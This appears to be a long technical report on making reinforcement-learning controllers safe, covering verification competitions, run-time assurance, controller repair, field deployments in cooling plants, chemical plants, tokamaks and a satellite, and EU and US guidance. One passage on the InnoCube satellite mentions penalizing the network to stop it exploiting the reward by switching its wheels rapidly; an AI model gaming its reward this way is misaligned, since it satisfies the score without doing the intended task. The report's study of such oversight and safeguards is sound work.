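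Run-time assurance switches control from the network to a simple backup controller when the system gets close to danger. Engineers first calculate the region from which the backup can always recover, and a monitor makes the switch before the system leaves it. For the car, the backup could be full braking. At 20 metres per second, a switch that takes half a second adds 10 metres to the 40-metre braking distance, so the monitor has to act at least 50 metres from the obstacle.

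The backup can be a linear controller that engineers already know how to analyse. The network can be opaque, and can even keep learning in service, because the proof holds whatever actions it takes. But this works only where a safe fallback exists, and an aircraft in flight can't stop the way a car can. If the monitor switches to the backup too readily, the plant may also lose most of the benefit of the learned controller.

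| Method | What engineers must know about the plant | What they prove |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | Its equations, the largest disturbances and the possible starting states | This network can't reach an unsafe state within a set time, or ever if the reachable set stops growing |
| Lyapunov certificate | Its equations throughout a region | The system settles at its target from anywhere in the region |
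| Barrier certificate | Its equations throughout a region | The system never enters an unsafe state |
| Shield | What each action can do in one step, and the losing set | The system stays safe with any network |
| Run-time assurance | How it behaves under the backup, and how long switching takes | The backup can always take over in time |

### Sizes and times in the 2026 competitions

Verification tools can now handle very large networks if the question concerns only the network. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues organized in July 2026, a typical question was whether every input in some range gives an acceptable output. The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, found a proof or a counterexample for 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part.

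One set of verification problems concerned 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden units. When researchers first verified these networks, checking a single property took between seconds and days, and some attempts never finished. The 2026 verification competition allowed 116 seconds per property.

Closed-loop systems, in which a network repeatedly controls a plant, are much smaller. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, tested four tools on 12 simulated problems of this kind. The networks had at most 1,000 units and five hidden layers, and the plants had at most 12 state variables. The table shows how long three of the tools took to reach a proof.

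| Task | State variables | Hidden units | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car for 5 s | 6 | 100 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Drone climbing to a set height in 5 s | 12 | 192 | 33 s | 58 min | No proof |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| Same robot, training on sets of states | 4 | 128 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
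| Spacecraft docking, first 40 s | 4 | 512 | No proof | No result | No proof |

CROWN-Reach had to split the drone's starting states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the drone safe only after shrinking the range of each uncertain starting value to a hundredth of its size.

The cart and pole was one of the hardest problems. The controller makes 50 decisions a second, so a ten-second test has 500 steps at which errors can build up. CORA was the only tool to reach a proof, which took almost four minutes. It first had to cut the range of each of the four starting measurements to 40% of its intended size, so the proof covers less than 3% of the intended combinations.

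*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a further difficulty. Some methods represent the network and the plant in the same mathematical form, so they can analyse both together but can't use the best techniques for networks. Other methods analyse the two separately and then have to connect results that are in different forms.

A small drone can be described with twelve state variables, but the simulated humanoid has about 30 times as many measurements, and a large process plant can have thousands. The size of the network may be less of an obstacle, since the compressed-air controller's network was small. A bigger problem is getting exact equations. The competition supplies them for every plant, but the researchers who trained the compressed-air controller had to build their simulator from factory measurements. Engineers can make a large plant manageable by verifying one control loop at a time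 and treating everything else as a disturbance of limited size, but they then have to show that the limit holds.

Verifiers also make mistakes. In Ladner and colleagues' competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and one unfinished tool did so 955 times. Rounding is a persistent problem because the proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. The organizers therefore include some questions with known answers, and eventually want each tool to produce a proof that other software can check. Vibecheck, which came second, had no recorded errors, although its developers had AI models, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, write it over two months.

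### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

If the proof fails, engineers can't approve the controller. Retraining it may remove the fault but create others elsewhere. In November 2026, Kresse and colleagues presented ReachECO, a method that changes the controller only where the proof fails.

Like the BOXES table, their controllers give one fixed action in each cell of the state space, although gradient methods train them in much the same way as a neural network. The verifier can look up the exact action in each cell, so it doesn't have to estimate a range of commands. The repair works as follows:

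1. The software runs a reachability analysis until some set of states could become unsafe.
2. It looks for a different action that would keep this set safe.
3. If there is none, the controller has to act earlier, so the software goes back one step and looks for a safe sequence of two actions, then three, and so on.
4. It combines the changes. This can take some searching, because two dangers may require different actions in the same cell.
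5. It adds the changes to the controller as a patch and resumes the analysis from the earliest step that they affect.

If the method succeeds, the repaired controller comes with a proof. It may also give up and return "unknown".

Kresse and colleagues first tried ReachECO on five controllers for a car following another car, a problem with two state variables. It repaired all five and proved that they would never cause a collision from about 96% of the states in which one is avoidable. This took about 2 seconds when the researchers supplied the exact losing set. The controllers' average reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861. Retraining similar controllers on their failures also led to a proof, but it took 25 seconds and changed the action in 97% of cells, compared with 8% for ReachECO.

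The docking problem was harder, taking more than 850 steps for every possible path to reach the target. Three controllers took between 15 minutes and just over an hour to repair and verify. One had been unsafe in 24% of simulated runs, and the patch changed 3,309 of its cells, less than a thousandth of one percent of the total. The verification went well beyond what the competition tools managed, because it covered more starting states and the whole approach to the target. But it applies to controllers the researchers designed to be easy to verify, and the competition's own network has still not been proved safe.

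In the third test, a car had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller was safe in all 1,000 simulated runs, yet the analysis found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The simulated car had almost never visited some of those cells. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the cells contained a rare fault that testing missed, or whether the original controller was safe and the analysis too cautious.

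Knowledge of the physics made the proofs much faster. On a smaller version of the car-following problem, verification and repair took 163 seconds when the researchers gave the software only the definition of a collision, and 3 seconds when they also supplied the losing set, which they could work out from the car's braking ability.

### Whether readable controllers are easier to verify

Small decision trees are easy to verify because each leaf is a short list of inequalities with a fixed action. Suppose a tree chooses u = −1 if x is above 0 and u = 1 otherwise, and the next x is x + u. To prove that x stays between −1 and 1, an engineer can use an ordinary logic solver to search for an x above 0 and up to 1 where x − 1 is outside the limits, and for an x from −1 to 0 where x + 1 is. Neither exists, which completes the proof. A larger tree needs more of these checks, and the plant's equations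 may make each one harder.

Neural networks are harder to verify because of their hidden units. The most common type, the ReLU, outputs either zero (inactive) or a weighted sum of its inputs (active). A network with 32 of them can have up to 2³², or about 4 billion, combinations of active and inactive units, each with its own linear formula. Verifiers avoid checking most of these combinations by showing that many units can't switch within the range of inputs being checked.

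Sasaki and colleagues note that verifying neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast on every large case. One of the test sets in Ladner and colleagues' competition shows why. It consists of ReLU networks built from logic puzzles with up to 100 yes-or-no variables. Each network can produce a certain output only if its puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for verifying every such network would also solve every such puzzle.

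Kohler and colleagues measured how the size of their small distilled networks affected verification time. For each task, they generated 500 random questions about whether any state in one range led to an action in another. Verification was much faster for the networks that scored best on the two measures of readability, which were running time and code size. They did not time verification of the trees, because trees need different software, which would have made the comparison unfair.

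This doesn't show that readability itself makes verification easier. In the robot task above, both networks had 128 hidden units and were equally hard to read, but training one of them on sets of states instead of single points let CORA verify it about 180 times as fast. Kresse and colleagues' docking controller had more than 300 million cells, far too many for anyone to read, but the analysis only had to cover those that the spacecraft could reach.

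### What a proof leaves out

The engineer asked only whether x stays within its limits, so the proof about the two-action tree is correct even though the tree can keep switching forever without reaching its target. A controller that never starts the compressors would keep the pressure below 8 bar, as required, but the factory would have no compressed air. A proof that the character in CoinRun never touches an enemy would not reveal that it ignores the coin.

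A proof can also cover fewer situations than its title suggests. In the competition's car-following problem, the gap starts at 79 to 100 metres, both cars begin within 0.2 metres per second of a set speed, and the car in front then brakes at a fixed setting for five seconds. A proof for this problem does not apply if another car cuts in 30 metres ahead.

A safety proof also depends on the model of the plant. If a new valve made the tank respond five times as strongly, the next level would be x + 5u = −1.5x, and the controller that was safe indefinitely with the old valve would soon overflow the tank. Small differences in the assumptions can also change the result. Two tools in Sasaki and colleagues' competition disagreed about whether a controller brings a pendulum within its limits in half a second. CORA proved that it does, using a model in which the network updates its command every 0.05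 seconds, while Immrax modeled the updates as continuous and found a case in which it doesn't.

The plant can also include a person. In another of these problems, a network advises a pilot how to climb or descend to avoid a second aircraft, and the pilot chooses how hard to accelerate. For one starting rate of descent, CORA proved the system safe if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

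Cameras make a controller harder to prove safe because nobody has an equation that produces every image a camera might record. One benchmark for steering an aircraft along a taxiway replaces the camera with a neural network that generates images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. A proof covers only the images this network can generate, which may leave out conditions such as a wet taxiway at dusk.

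Someone also has to decide what to prove. Kohler and colleagues give the example of checking whether a lunar lander's controller ever pushes downwards when it is close to the ground. They describe choosing questions that cover every risk as an open problem. In the docking task, the speed limit is 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 metres per second for every metre of distance, so the spacecraft may approach at 0.41 metres per second from 100 metres away but has to slow down as it gets closer. Writing this rule requires an understanding of docking, although verification software can check it without any insight into the network.

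## Reinforcement learning in working plants, buildings and spacecraft

Since about 2016, engineers have used learned controllers to run a small number of real cooling systems, industrial plants and fusion experiments, and one satellite. None of the main published accounts describes a mathematical proof of safety or a policy that a person could read in full. The engineers relied on simulators, limits on the controller's commands, periods of human review and a safe way to switch the controller off. They also tried to understand parts of what the controllers had learned, and in one project they chose which version to install largely on that basis.

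### Google's data centres

In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended settings for data-centre cooling, which operators applied by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators learned from the system, for example, that spreading the load over more equipment saved energy. But applying the recommendations took too much effort, so Google let the system control the cooling directly.

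Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system picks the combination with the lowest predicted use that satisfies its safety limits. It discards settings whose effects it can't predict with confidence. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen settings against a separate list of limits. Operators can return to the site's conventional rules at any time, and the system switches to those rules automatically if it violates a limit. Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

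Gamble and Gao report that cooling efficiency was about 12% better at launch and about 30% better after nine months. These are company figures that compare the system with the data centres' earlier performance, so other changes over the same period may have contributed. One operator was surprised that the system had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. People worked this out by watching the system, without examining its neural networks.

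### Trials in two commercial buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues worked with Trane, a supplier of building-control systems, to adapt Google's method to two sites (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The controller received 50 measurements and chose up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. The reward was minus the energy used in each five-minute step.

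The controller has no policy network. At each step, it works as follows:

1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obey 59 fixed rules.
2. For each combination, ten neural networks predict the average power over the next 15 minutes. They also predict the highest or lowest value of each of 24 measurements that have limits.
3. It adds a safety margin to each predicted measurement, which grows with the disagreement among the networks, and discards any combination that could break a limit.
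4. It usually picks the combination with the lowest predicted power, again after adding a margin for disagreement. In 5% of decisions, it explores by trying a promising combination that the networks disagree about.

The following invented example has a limit of 45 °F on the water temperature:

| Combination | Predicted power | Predicted temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 ± 10 kW | 44.2 ± 0.3 °F | Counts as 410 kW, chosen |
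| B | 390 ± 30 kW | 44.3 ± 0.4 °F | Counts as 420 kW |
| C | 370 ± 10 kW | 44.9 ± 0.3 °F | Could reach 45.2 °F, discarded |

An engineer can look up why the controller rejected C, in units that facility managers already use. Luo and colleagues chose this search because they found it hard to build a policy network that would satisfy every constraint. They also used a fixed horizon instead of a discount factor, partly because facility managers find it easier to understand. But a controller with a 15-minute horizon can't learn to cool a building at night for the following afternoon. Even deciding how many chillers to run required planning two hours ahead, so the researchers left that decision to hand-written rules.

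The predictions were easy to read but at first misleading. The conventional controller had kept many settings unchanged in the historical data, so the networks learned to predict energy use from the other measurements alone. Their predictions were accurate on that data but useless for choosing a setting, much as the ventilation controller's Q-network tracked returns closely but ranked actions badly.

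The researchers found the fault with tests based on a few dozen relationships that cooling experts expected and the data confirmed. For example, two chillers use more electricity than one when the building needs about 200 tons of cooling (some 700 kilowatts of heat removed), but less when it needs 800 tons. For each test, they took a recorded state, changed one setting and compared the predicted change in energy use with the expected one. The average error on these tests became their main criterion for installing a new model. They accepted some models that predicted energy use less accurately overall because these models better predicted the effects of changing the settings.

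This is the clearest case in which engineers approved a field controller partly by testing whether it had learned the right relationships. But the tests covered only relationships the experts already knew, and the controller also learned things nobody had told it. For example, the supply water had a limit of 45 °F on the main sensor, but at one point a sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main one. The controller set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced water at 45 °F on the main sensor. An operator who saw only the 47 °F setting would probably have thought it was an error.

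Writing down the limits was also difficult. Facility managers could say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but had never had to list every rule in advance. Some of their rules conflicted, leaving no permitted settings. The researchers regularly compared the learned controller's choices with the conventional controller's, and found that the conventional one sometimes broke the new limits because those limits were tighter than necessary.

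The learned controller's settings took effect in the building only after an operator turned a switch. Control returned to the conventional system automatically if the learned controller went too far past a limit or found no permitted settings, and people could also switch the learned controller off. In either case, an operator had to turn it back on by hand.

To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the two controllers for three months at each site. They excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use complex, and kept within the comfort limits about as well as the conventional one. It saved less in hot weather, when the equipment was running near its maximum and the controller had few choices. The developers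 ran the evaluation themselves, but this comparison is much stronger evidence than Google's before-and-after figures.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats the trials as two field experiments, not as proof of lasting, widespread use. It doesn't count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the public evidence may describe only predictive control, in which a program uses a model to compare possible commands. Luo and colleagues call the data-centre algorithm similar to their own, which learns from the results of its actions and retrains every day. With a 15-minute horizon, however, reinforcement learning differs little from predictive control.

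### A distillation column and a gas plant

The longest-documented example in the chemical industry is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, which purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two of its valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible. Neither PID controllers nor the plant's more advanced conventional software could do this. Yokogawa (2022), a maker of industrial control systems, announced with the plant's owner that a reinforcement learning controller had run the column for 35 days.

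Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, which now owns the plant. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller in it. They then compared the controller's actions with their own knowledge of the process, and retrained it if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy savings were unclear. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommended valve settings and typed in the ones they accepted. The controller moved the valves itself only after this period.

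ENEOS therefore required a kind of interpretability for the controller's behaviour, but not for the form of its policy. The controller still surprised operators after the review. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. They could stop it and return to the normal control system, and the existing alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed active throughout. Staff say that operators are now comfortable with it and that people can learn from its unusual valve movements.

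Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of testing. According to Sakura, the controller has now run for more than four years, apart from regular shutdowns, without problems caused by the model. He says steam use is about 40% lower than under manual control. These results come only from the supplier and the customer. Some of the saving may come from automating a manual task rather than from reinforcement learning in particular.

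The algorithm is called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming. Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant* includes a comment that it can learn a robust policy from a limited number of trials despite using many sensors and valves. A kernel method bases its estimates on how closely the current state resembles stored examples. An engineer could in principle explain the controller's decisions by showing operators the most similar examples. Neither Sakura's talk nor Yokogawa's account of the plant describes such a display. Operators got to know the controller by comparing its recommendations with what they would have done.

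In October 2025, Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco announced that several controllers using the same algorithm were running part of the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This part of the plant uses liquid chemicals called amines to absorb acidic gases from natural gas, then uses steam to drive those gases out of the amines. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* reports initial reductions of 10–15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in electricity use. Detailed evaluation was still under way, and the companies did not explain in the announcement how they made the comparison.

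Yokogawa trained and evaluated the controllers in a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. It connected them to the plant's existing control system to use that system's safety functions. Because several controllers act on connected equipment, an operator trying to explain one command may need to know what the others are about to do.

### Plasma in a tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines extremely hot plasma with magnetic fields for nuclear fusion research. In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported in *Nature* that a neural network had controlled the plasma in the centre's TCV tokamak by setting the voltages on 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. They trained the network entirely in a simulator, rewarding it for giving the plasma a chosen position, shape and current. A conventional controller started each experiment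 and handed control to the network at a set time.

Conventional designs use several controllers for this task, each with its own job, so an engineer can examine them separately. The network replaced them with no such divisions. TCV holds a plasma for only a few seconds, so operators could not review the network's commands one at a time, as operators did at Yokkaichi. The researchers had to check the network in the simulator beforehand and study the recordings afterwards.

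In 2024, Jaemin Seo and colleagues reported experiments on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego that used two neural networks. One predicted how likely the plasma was to develop a tearing instability, which can end an experiment. The other was trained by reinforcement learning to keep the pressure high without letting the predicted risk exceed a limit. An operator can read the predicted risk and compare it with what happens, even though both networks are opaque.

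### A satellite that turns itself

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports the first time a learned controller turned a satellite in orbit, on 30 October 2025. The satellite, InnoCube, weighs 4.2 kilograms and turns by speeding up or slowing down three small wheels. The controller is a neural network with 39 inputs, three layers of 64 units, three outputs and about 11,000 parameters. The 1991 satellite rules did a similar task with a table of 45 cells. The onboard software treats the network as a black box that receives measurements and returns a command for each wheel once a second.

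The reward is easier to read than the network and reflects some of the designers' worries. Djebko and colleagues trained the first version of the network with no limit on how fast the satellite could turn. The operators then set a limit of 20 degrees per second, so the team retrained the network with a penalty for exceeding 10 degrees per second. They also penalized abrupt changes of command, to stop the network from exploiting the reward by switching the wheels rapidly back and forth.

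A separate program, called the Safety Cage, monitored the satellite. The researchers first listed ways in which a faulty controller could do damage, such as spinning the satellite fast enough to strain its antennas. They then limited the wheels' speed and acceleration. If any monitored value exceeded its limit, the Safety Cage would turn the learned controller off and leave the satellite idle until operators on the ground reset it. Idling was safe because InnoCube's solar panels produce enough power even when the satellite tumbles. Each unsupervised experiment could last at most 15 minutes.

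In one test, the network made seven turns in a row and each time brought all three angles to within 1 degree of the target. InnoCube's conventional controller, essentially a PID controller without the integral term, did so in three turns out of seven. The satellite's original mission needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees, and nobody had tuned the conventional controller for high performance, so the comparison doesn't show that learning was necessary. Djebko and colleagues present it only as a reference. The measurements came from the satellite's own gyroscopes, so they show how far it turned from its starting orientation but not where it actually pointed.

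For the six turns that started from the same position, the network took almost twice as long in orbit as in simulation, an average of 69 seconds compared with 37. The real wheels sometimes failed to respond to commands at low speed, and they could take up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on. The simulator included neither problem. The network still reached the target each time.

### How much these sites relied on interpretability

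Operators or engineers could stop the controller in every one of these industrial and space projects, and nobody had to understand its policy to do so. The projects differ more in how people checked it before giving it direct control:

| System | Form of the controller | Checks before or during early use | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centres | Neural networks and a search over settings | Operators applied an earlier system's recommendations by hand | The site's conventional rules |
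| Two commercial buildings | Ten neural networks and a search over settings | Tests of known relationships, comparison with the conventional controller | The conventional controller |
| Yokkaichi column | Kernel-based policy | Simulation, engineers' review, six months of manual entry | The normal control system |
| Fadhili gas plant | Several kernel-based policies | Simulation, introduction in three phases | The existing system's safety functions |
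| InnoCube satellite | Neural network | Simulation, short tests under live supervision | An idle state |

The engineers used explanations mainly to find faults and build confidence during development, and used limits and fallbacks to control the remaining risk. But a limit can't reveal that a controller saves energy by relying on a faulty sensor, or that it has learned nothing about the effect of a setting. The engineers in the building trials found both problems by studying the controller's predictions and choices.

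The record is also selective. Companies chose tasks where a conventional system could take over or the equipment could safely stop, so their experience is weak evidence about machines with neither option. Most of the accounts come from people who built, sold or bought the controllers and had little reason to publicize a failed trial. None of these sources compares a readable policy with an opaque one on the same equipment, so they can't show how much performance a plant would lose by using a readable one.

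### What the law and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers must design such a system so that the organizations using it can interpret its output and use it properly, and must provide instructions that describe its limitations. The people overseeing the system must be able to notice faults, override it and stop it, but the Act does not require them to be able to read its policy.

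These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* notes that the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the date for critical infrastructure moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by the safety laws listed in one section of the Act.

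*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendment moved machinery to a sectoral approach to avoid overlap between the AI Act and the EU's machinery regulation. A further legal act under the machinery regulation will set the technical duties for high-risk AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that until then, the regulation's essential health and safety requirements still apply, although it has no harmonized standards for AI yet.

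Many learned controllers may fall outside the high-risk category. Lewis Silkin notes that not every AI system in a listed sector counts as high-risk. A controller that saves energy while separate equipment prevents accidents may not be a safety component. But the Act's 2024 definition also includes components whose failure would endanger people or property, so a supplier has to show that the separate protection works. The butadiene column would probably not fall under the infrastructure category, because chemical production isn't listed there.

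On 3 December 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, published guidance for plant operators with seven other agencies, titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers and equipment that control physical processes. The guidance lists lack of explainability as a risk because it makes errors harder to diagnose and correct, slows recovery and complicates audits. It recommends exploring interpretable models where possible, but says it is an "open question" whether existing explanation tools are adequate for industrial plants.

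CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore also recommend measures that don't depend on explanations. They advise operators to log the AI's inputs and outputs, set thresholds for returning to conventional control, and test the system away from the plant first. They also advise limiting the AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. That last recommendation is hard to follow in practice. Google gave up manual approval because it took too much work, and a tokamak controller sends 10,000 commands a second, which is too fast for a person to approve each one.

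The guidance also warns that staff may lose the skills they would need if the AI failed. This weakens the argument that a plant can always return to manual operation. At Yokkaichi, operators used to adjust the two valves every 15 minutes. After more than four years of automatic control they get far less practice, so manual operation may work less well as a fallback than it did during the trial.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covered supervised and unsupervised learning and left reinforcement learning to a later edition. In spaceflight, Djebko and colleagues took the idea of the Safety Cage from a European handbook on machine learning. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that AI systems may not meet the strict standards for safety certification, and that most technical standards for AI were written for office and business computing.

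### When a conventional controller would do

The December 2025 guidance advises operators to consider established technology before AI, and ENEOS did this informally by leaving its working PID loops in place. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, April 2026) proposes a way to assess whether to use a learned controller before training one.

Their test uses model predictive control (MPC) as the conventional alternative. At each step, MPC uses a model to find the sequence of commands that best meets an objective over a short period, applies the first command and then plans again. An engineer can read the model and the objective, and see the predicted effect of the planned commands. The test needs a model of the system and recorded measurements, and has two parts.

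The first part asks how much better MPC would perform if it knew everything the model leaves out. The researchers estimate how large the unknown disturbances can be from the recorded data, then simulate many possible disturbances. They run one MPC that ignores them and another that knows them in advance. The knowledge advantage is:

κ = average of [ 1 − (cost with perfect knowledge / cost with the ordinary model) ]

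If the ordinary controller's cost is 100 and the perfectly informed controller's is 89, κ is 0.11. When κ is low, even perfect knowledge would hardly help, so learning is unlikely to be worthwhile.

If κ is high, the second part tests whether the missing knowledge can be learned. It subtracts the model's predictions from the real measurements and checks whether the errors depend on the state and the command. Purely random errors don't, so a learner could not predict them. Some dependence appears by chance in any limited dataset. The researchers estimate how much by pairing the errors from one recorded run with the states and commands from another. The learnability is:

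ρ = (measured dependence − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

or zero if this is negative. For example, a measured dependence of 0.6 and a chance level of 0.2 give ρ = 0.5.

Schulte and colleagues checked the test by training two reinforcement learning algorithms on five simulated problems. The table gives the average cost of the better algorithm, where lower is better.

| Problem and what the model leaves out | κ | ρ | MPC's cost | Learned controller's cost |
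|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, random changes in velocity | 0.11 | Not needed | 101.4 | 103.5 |
| Cart and pole, random changes in all four measurements | 0.88 | 0 | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| Cart and pole, friction and an uneven track | 0.98 | 0.98 | 104.2 | 96.3 |
| Chemical reactor, wrong reaction rates | 0.003 | Not needed | 1,332 | 1,346 |
| Drone in two dimensions, airflow near the ground | 0.04 | Not needed | 4.07 | 4.59 |

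The test was right on all five problems. On the uneven track, all five training runs of the better algorithm beat MPC, while the other algorithm failed to learn at all. On the other four problems, no run of the better algorithm beat MPC. Where the test result was against using learning, the test took between 3 and 10 minutes, while training and tuning took from 21 minutes to more than 3 hours.

Five problems are too few to establish where the threshold should be. None of them had a κ between 0.11 and 0.88, so an engineer can't use the results to interpret a value of 0.4. Only one problem passed both parts, and Schulte and colleagues stress that a pass means only that learning may help. The test also compares only costs. A plant's operators might reasonably choose MPC for its readable model even where a learned controller would do slightly better.

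The test would probably struggle with the systems that companies have chosen for reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues preferred learning partly because they didn't have to build and maintain a detailed physical model of each building. The test needs some model to start from, even if engineers fit it to data. Their controller also had to predict 24 measurements that had to stay within limits. In a separate experiment, Schulte and colleagues found that estimating the disturbances took about two minutes for a system with two measured outputs and more than an hour for one with eight. With ten outputs, the estimation was still unfinished when they stopped it after two hours. Plant operators who are prepared to spend six months reviewing a controller could let the test run much longer, but the time rises steeply with every added measurement.
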